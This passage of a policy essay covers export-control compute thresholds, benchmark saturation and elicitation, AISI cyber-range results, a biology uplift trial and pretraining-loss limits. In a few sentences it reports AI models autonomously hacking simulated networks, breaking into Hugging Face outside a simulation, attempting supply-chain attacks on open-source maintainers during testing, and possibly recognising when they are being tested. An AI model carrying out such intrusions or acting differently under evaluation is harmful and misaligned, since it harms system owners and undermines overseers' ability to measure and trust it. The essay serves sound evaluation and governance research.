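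Tying the limit to the market also meant that it didn't reflect how dangerous the computers' uses could be. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress justifying the new limit covered 22 of them. A weapons simulation that needed 25,000 MTOPS in 1998 was no less useful to a foreign military in October 2000, when computers of that speed stopped needing a licence.

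Officials sometimes misjudged the market too. They justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten named companies would be selling servers with 32 Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten, Unisys, was making them. The Commerce Department had relied on information from the industry, which wanted a higher limit. Agencies also disagreed about clusters. The State Department thought clusters had made the controls unworkable, while the Defense Department concluded in an analysis that a cluster could not match a single large machine.

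By 2004, ordinary computers had caught up with the 1996 limit. New desktops were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and many of them would have needed a licence for export to China under that limit.

### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its new formula was

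APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

Each R is one processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits. Each W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, or 0.3 for all others. The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each kind of machine usually reached on real problems. The new limit was 0.75.

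The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives examples using a processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle. Its rate is 0.0052 trillion operations per second, which the weight of 0.3 reduces to 0.00156. A Cray supercomputer that joins 1,024 of these processors through a specially designed network scores 1.6, about twice the limit. But if a buyer divides the same number of processors among 256 servers, four in each, and links the servers by Ethernet, the cluster scores 0.00624, because the rule counts only its fastest server.

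That gap was deliberate. China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and American officials knew they could not control the ordinary parts used to build them. They kept the limit for specialised machines that only a few companies could make. The new measure lasted longer partly because it was no longer meant to limit a country's total computing power.

APP also ignored arithmetic on short numbers, which had inflated some MTOPS scores by up to a factor of two. Leaving it out made sense for weapons simulations, which need long, precise numbers. But AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A chip that could handle only those would have scored zero under APP however fast it was, so officials needed another measure when they turned to AI chips.

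### Designing chips to fit the rules

The measure they chose was total processing performance (TPP), or speed times bit length, which brought short numbers back. If a chip supports several number formats, its highest score counts. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. A second measure, added in 2023, accounts for the size of the chip:

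performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 |

The October 2022 rule covered chips with a processing performance score of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the A100's full processing speed but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, had more than three times the processing performance set in the rule but could still legally be sold to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model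 on H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the rule. The new rule also covered any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have avoided the rule by dividing an H100 into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and selling them together. Those chips would still have a density of 19.4, so the new rule would cover them. The manufacturer would have had to divide the H100 into ten chips to avoid it.

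A band below these limits covered moderately powerful chips. It began at a TPP of 2,400 if the density was at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just short of both thresholds. It was as large as an H100 but had about 15% of the H100's processing performance.

The 2023 limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that few people would call a strategic threat. It had a TPP of about 5,300, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090 D, to get below the limit of 4,800.

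### What TPP leaves out

The H20 is weak by TPP but has more memory bandwidth than the H100, meaning that it can read data from its memory faster. A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's weights. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, has 70 gigabytes of weights. If reading them is the bottleneck, the speed for a single user is the memory bandwidth divided by 70 gigabytes:

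- H20: 4,000 / 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 / 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

The H20 is about a fifth faster at this task. It loses that advantage when serving many users at once, because a chip can then read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token, so arithmetic limits its speed. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it cannot exceed about 2,100 tokens per second in total. The H100 can reach about 14,000. By this simplified calculation, which ignores the memory that each user's conversation takes up, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users.

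TPP is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a chip can train a model, since training is mostly arithmetic. It is a much worse guide to how fast a chip can run one, and running models for longer has become another way to make them more capable. GAO pointed out in 2000 that MTOPS also ignored memory.

The US government closed this gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or data-exchange bandwidth. But three months later the government said it would grant the licences.

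### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received a 25% fee, according to a law firm's account on JD Supra. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

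The bureau seems to have set these limits to fit existing products, as officials did with MTOPS. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is only 1% higher. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above it. The TPP of the strongest Nvidia chip that China could hope to buy legally rose 6.7-fold, from 2,368 to 15,832.

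The rule makes it much harder to design a chip just to fit its limits. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it, so a new equivalent of the A800 or H20 would not qualify. Sales of each chip to China also cannot exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers, so the cap for a chip made only for China would be zero. An independent American laboratory has to test samples before export, so officials no longer depend on the manufacturer's data sheet alone.

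Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. But technology had changed in two ways since 2022, with opposite implications for export controls.

### Faster chips and better use of chips

Chips get faster, so a speed that was once exceptional becomes ordinary. A fixed limit then catches desktop computers and gaming cards.

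Developers also get more capability out of each chip. The H100's TPP is the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers because the chip processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast. A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers can therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same chip. Algorithms also improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a cluster of H20s can match what the same number of H100s could train about 21 months earlier. At tenfold a year, the delay is about 10 months. These better methods are a reason to lower a limit, while faster hardware is a reason to raise it, as with thresholds on training compute.

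When governments have changed their limits, they have nearly always raised them. Manufacturers can count the sales they lose because of an old limit, and they lobby for a higher one. No one loses sales when a chip below the limit becomes more useful to a foreign weapons programme, so there is much less pressure to lower a limit.

Raising a limit is easier to defend if the limit is meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Algorithmic progress that reaches both countries does not change the ratio between their computing resources. If American companies have as many chips as Chinese companies, and their chips are 6.7 times as fast, they keep that advantage however efficient training becomes. For this purpose, a limit set at a fixed fraction of the best American chip's TPP would make more sense than a fixed TPP. But it would do nothing to stop a Chinese laboratory from reaching a particular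 level of danger a year or two after an American one.

### Do the controls still limit total computing capacity?

A chip limit can be worth having even if it only makes large training runs so expensive that a country can afford fewer of them. Matching the arithmetic performance of 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s. At their rated power, the H20s draw 27 megawatts compared with 7 for the H100s, and coordinating so many chips is harder. Clusters of desktop computers defeated the MTOPS limits because the parts were cheap and widely available. Getting around a limit by clustering AI accelerators is harder because they are expensive and only a few companies make good ones.

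Chinese companies could also avoid the limits by renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China or certain other countries. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, which the bureau considers less of a threat. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass chips on, though American companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

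The market's reaction is evidence that access to these chips still matters. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule appeared, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. If Chinese chips were a good substitute, customers would have had little reason to commit so much money to renting American ones abroad. The count covers less than three weeks, though, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once data centres get licences. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

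SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about a million chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at a combined TPP of 790 million over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinds it. A million chips is a very large leak, but China might still have bought many more if it could have ordered them openly.

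Legal sales now matter at least as much. If American customers had received a million H200s, the 50% cap would allow 500,000 to go to China, which together would have as much processing performance as 3.3 million H20s. Officials can approve fewer, but The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals. The controls probably still hold down China's total capacity, but by 2026 the amount depended more on licensing decisions and enforcement than on the rule's TPP limit.

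The cap and the remote-access rule both limit the total amount of computing power, which MTOPS, APP and the early TPP rules did not. Executive Order 14110 had moved in the same direction in 2023. Ansari recounts that it required reports on clusters with fast internal networks and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. A limit on the total is harder to avoid by redesigning a chip or linking many weak ones, but it is also harder to enforce, because officials need to know who owns and uses the chips, and that information isn't on a data sheet.

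Meters built into the chips could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to put enough of them into use. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Even on the shortest estimate, it would take longer than any MTOPS limit lasted.

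## When do benchmark scores stop tracking dangerous capability?

A benchmark tests a finished model directly, so it avoids the problems of counting training operations or rating chips. But a regulator who judges danger by a score still assumes that the score reflects what the model can do and that someone could use this ability to cause real harm. Either assumption can be wrong on its own. A model can do more than its score suggests if testers gave it poor tools, and a model that answers virology questions better than most virologists may still be little help to an amateur in a laboratory.

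### How quickly benchmarks run out

Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale by relating capability to score with an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens near 100%, which produces saturation. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a capability gain of 0.3 raises a score of 50% to 57% but a score of 95% only to 96%, and chance variation between runs can easily hide a gain that small. Scores near zero hide progress in the same way, since the same capability gain raises a score of 5% only to about 7%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced visual puzzles that people could solve and models could not, and it generally disregards scores below 5% because a model can get that far by luck or crude tricks.

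The same equation implies that a test that separates similar models well also stops being useful sooner. A score rises from 10% to 90% as capability grows by 4.4/α, where α is the benchmark's slope. In the data of Ho and colleagues, frontier capability grew by about 0.55 a year, so that rise would take eight years on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and two years on one with a slope of 4. Three well-known benchmarks have lasted no longer than two years.

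| Benchmark | Best score at or near release | Score in November 2026 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2%, with tools (Claude Fable 5.2) | 22 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8 months |

The early scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Anthropic published the later score for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, when it released Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the later ARC scores, which the benchmark's organisers verified, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If capability grew by 0.55 a year, as it did in the older data, ARC-AGI-2 would need a slope of about 8 for its scores to have risen as fast as they did. Either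 its scores rise very steeply with capability, or capability has grown faster than it did in the older data.

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, a bill could include a benchmark score that no model came close to when it was drafted, but that every leading model had passed by the time the law applied.

Faulty questions can stop a test from measuring improvement before scores reach 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 6% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 94%, and a higher score suggests that the model has memorised the mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU in 2024 and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain errors. The figure was 57% among the virology questions they checked, so the scores were least reliable in a subject that matters a great deal for biological risk. Repairing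 a benchmark, however, interrupts the record of scores used to track change. Humanity's Last Exam now has an official refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That score can't be compared with the 8% of early 2025 because the questions are different.

Leaked questions, by contrast, make a model look more capable than it is. Models train on text from the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. To measure the effect, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems in 2024 to match GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, although the strongest models of the time showed little drop. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of puzzles of the same type. *ARC Prize 2025*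 (2026), a report on a competition built around ARC-AGI-2, describes "new forms of overfitting", meaning improvement on the test that does not carry over to other problems, and concludes that the benchmark has to keep changing.

### Scores depend on the setup

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Weak elicitation produces a score that is too low, sometimes far too low. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra solved every task. A regulator who examined only the strongest model would have chosen Astra based on the second result but not the first.

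Spending also affects scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, gives three scores on ARC-AGI-2 from late 2025. The winner of a competition with tight limits on computing reached 24%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The company Poetiq reached 54% at $30 a task by having Gemini 3 Pro propose solutions, check them and revise them repeatedly. The systems differ in more than cost, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spending. Still, a regulatory threshold of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 would have covered only Poetiq's system, and would have missed Gemini 3 Pro itself when it was run more cheaply.

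The consulting firm Booz Allen ran into this problem when it ranked 18 models by how far each got in attacking a computer network. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth with 13. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm then overturned its own ranking by pairing Sonnet 5 with inexpensive added software.

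A regulator who writes a score into a rule has to specify the test setup, or developers will choose whichever one suits them. But an attacker can use any setup, including software that appears after the test. Results can also be less informative when a model recognises that it is being tested. A score is therefore better evidence of the minimum a model can do than of the maximum.

### The UK's cyber ranges

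The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make its tests more like real attacks by building cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into by itself, linking many steps and recovering when one fails. One of AISI's first, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

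Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's multi-step network attack test, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. The network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

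OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the range, also succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 and became the first model to complete a harder range with industrial control systems. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be luck. It would also matter little to an attacker who can keep trying, because at a 30% success rate, four independent attempts give a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

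AISI warned in April that cyber ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It had also underestimated how fast models were improving. AISI measures a model's cyber time horizon, the length of task it can complete reliably, by the time a human expert would need for the task. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year instead of about threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the earlier projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

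AISI spent five months building its hardest range, Zero Energy, so by its own February estimate the models' time horizon would have doubled during construction. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes separate groups of Windows systems for the company's offices, network administrators and research staff, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI planted no weak route for the model to find. Each model got a computer on the network but no login credentials, and its only goal was to recover a secret that gives administrative control of the research systems.

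AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December.

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%, though this doesn't prove that it always succeeds.

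The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect the public versions, because OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. AISI switched off one of Windows' security features because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

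AISI also mistakenly set up the range with a router fault that let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer machines. The results are good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. If all three models had this advantage, it can't explain why only GPT-5.6 Sol failed. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start inside the network separately from those that start outside.

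Zero Energy went from unsolved to solved on every attempt between one generation of models and the next, so its success rate never separated models of intermediate ability. Time and cost can still separate models after they all succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took about 40% of GPT-6 Astra's median time and money. But these measures are better evidence of how many attacks someone could afford than of how difficult an attack the model could carry out.

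Other cyber tests from the same period give very different impressions of how much room models have left to improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The security company Irregular tested the same model on real software and hardware in four tiers of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top tier, "Elite". The model did better on the hard tier than on the medium one, so human ratings are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. A regulator who looked only at ExploitBench would conclude that there was nothing left to measure. The Elite tier alone would not have distinguished GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored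 zero there.

### Do biology scores predict laboratory results?

A cyber range has the model carry out the attack, but a biology benchmark usually just asks questions, and making a virus also requires handling cells and equipment. By 2025, frontier models outscored experts on several of these benchmarks, including tests of virology knowledge and of finding faults in laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this ability helped people with almost no laboratory experience.

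The study randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

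Five tasks together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for that measure | 27% | 12% |
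| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no significant difference to the main measure. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected them to more than double the success rate, so even people who knew the field misjudged how much the models' benchmark ability would help participants. Only the last comparison in the table is statistically significant, and it excludes everyone who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Participants with AI models did tend to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, their estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the other group (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

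So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only 36% of the time if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, and 73% of the time if it had tripled them. The result is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they doubled a beginner's small chance of completing the tasks.

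The transcripts help explain the gap between benchmark questions and laboratory practice. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not see the mistakes. An expert might have corrected them or asked a better question. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, presumably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. More use of AI did not predict success.

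Much of this evidence is out of date. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only six weeks into the eight-week trial, and the researchers published their results six months after the trial ended. A newer model that no longer makes mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles they saw, but it would help less with manual skill. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate even for its own time, because someone might have added better tools. The trial still gives later studies a baseline success rate for people without AI and a list of the steps where help made a difference.

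Tests that come closer to real harm tend to take longer, so their results have less time left before they go out of date. A developer can run a question set in an afternoon, but by the time a laboratory trial is finished, the model it tested may be two generations old.

In cybersecurity, a model's ability can lead to harm more directly, because the model can act through a computer without a person to carry out the steps. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face outside any simulation. But benchmark scores can still mislead. The UK's science ministry (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's own public code. Their *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

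### Ruling danger out

Low scores can be more informative than high ones. A model can help someone make a weapon only if it knows the relevant science, so a model that fails simple questions about that science is probably not much help. Passing meets only one of several conditions, because the user also needs materials, skill, time and the intention to do harm.

Invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would greatly help an amateur. Of the models that would help, 95% score high on a biology test. Of those that would not, half also score high, because they know the facts but cannot guide someone through the work. After a high score, the chance of danger is

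(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%

The low score cut the estimate to about 1%, roughly a tenth of its earlier value, while the high score less than doubled it.

Saturation removes this advantage. If 95% of harmless models come to score high as well, the estimate stays at 10% whatever the result. Poor elicitation weakens the advantage too, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to raise it. If they bring out so little of a model's ability that only 60% of the dangerous models score high, a low score reduces the estimate only from 10% to about 8%.

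### How companies decide once tests stop reassuring them

The leading developers' safety policies set capability thresholds that describe what a model could enable. Crossing one usually means stronger safeguards and tighter security. OpenAI's top level for cybersecurity, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security.

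OpenAI acted before it had shown that the model was at that level. It later classed GPT-6 Astra and its successors as Critical, and Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support this. The results closely fit the second part of the definition, since the models received a goal and devised the attack themselves. A network without defenders may not count as a hardened target, and the setup error adds to the doubt. But if OpenAI had waited for a test without these flaws, it would have released the models with weaker protection.

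Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for helping people make known weapons and a higher one for helping them make new ones. It treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the system card, the safety report released with the model in September 2026. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests for these thresholds would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

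The trial by Hong and colleagues does not contradict the lower classification, because it involved older models and complete beginners, and a company deciding how to protect a newer model also has to consider users with some training. If the classification is a false alarm, it mainly harms biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses. Anthropic reduces that harm by releasing some models in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model, with extra safeguards in Fable against dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity.

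Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to test because it concerns the pace of a whole company's work. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic set the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said it had not reached that point but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Benchmark scores are unlikely to show whether it has, since even a doubling of the yearly gain in training efficiency could be mistaken for noise in the scores.

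Anthropic's other evidence was weak too. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and pointed to its own earlier research, in which people struggled to answer similar questions accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could fully automate it.

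In a November filing, Anthropic treated its research-acceleration threshold as met, based on expected rather than observed capability. That is defensible when observation would come too late. If AI does double the pace of research, a company that waits a year for data to confirm it will have made two years' worth of progress at the old rate before it acts. But outsiders cannot check an expectation by repeating a test, as they can with a test result. A company could also lower its expectations to delay a costly safeguard.

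Anthropic has acknowledged part of this problem. It had hoped that thresholds defined in advance would give the industry clear points at which to act together, but it found what it called a "zone of ambiguity" instead. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July provides for regular risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. A reviewer can question the reasoning behind a decision even when no test settles it, as METR did, and can notice when a company keeps relying on a benchmark that its models have outgrown.

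## Would pretraining loss be a more durable measure?

Cyber ranges and laboratory trials take months to build or run, and the next generation of models can be too capable for them to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. Pretraining loss is the average error a model makes in predicting text, and companies already track it during every large training run.

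Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The proposal, quoted at length in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), does not say where the first limit should be. But Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

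### What loss measures

A language model that has read "I really like" gives every possible next token a probability. If the next token is "chocolate" and the model gave it probability p, the error on that token is −ln p. That comes to 0 if the model was certain, 0.69 if it gave "chocolate" a 50% chance and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Loss is the mean of these errors over all n tokens of a text:

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p_i

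*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the chocolate example, explains that log-perplexity is another name for the same average. Perplexity is e^L, or about 2.5 at a loss of 0.90, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens each time.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because text takes fewer bits to store when more of it can be predicted. A thousand tokens compress to about 1,300 bits at a loss of 0.904 and about 1,060 bits at a loss of 0.732. Pachocki thinks that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in compression.

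Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss does not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. Suppose last year's methods needed 10^26 FLOP to reach a loss of 0.80 and this year's need 10^25. A compute threshold of 10^26 covers only last year's model, but a limit at a loss of 0.80 covers both, and nobody has to estimate g. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in a personal comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase.

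Developers can also measure pretraining loss before they begin reinforcement learning, and it does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on 4 December, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks loss reflects capability far better than total training compute does. Kaplan objects only to basing a limit on it.

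### Comparing models that split text differently

Loss is an average per token, and companies split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose that two models read the same 1,000-byte file. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80, and the other splits it into 320 tokens and has a loss of 0.625:

- 250 × 0.80 = 200
- 320 × 0.625 = 200

The total error is the same, so the models compress the file equally well. But a limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first.

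Davidmanheim pointed out this problem on the day of the proposal. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected limit would make them look closer to the limit than they are. Several OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy because the total error can be divided by the file's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. This gives 0.2 per byte for both models.

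Choosing the text is harder. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and poetry badly, so which side of the limit a company falls on depends on the text chosen. Every company would have to test its models on the same text, with the same amount of preceding context, and none could have trained on that text or close copies of it. A private codebase is unlikely to be in a rival's training data, but the company that owns it may have trained its models on very similar code.

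OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses cannot yet be compared directly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's text, and Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's. Even Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, far below the level at which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the companies use different data and units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

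### Did pretraining really speed up in 2026?

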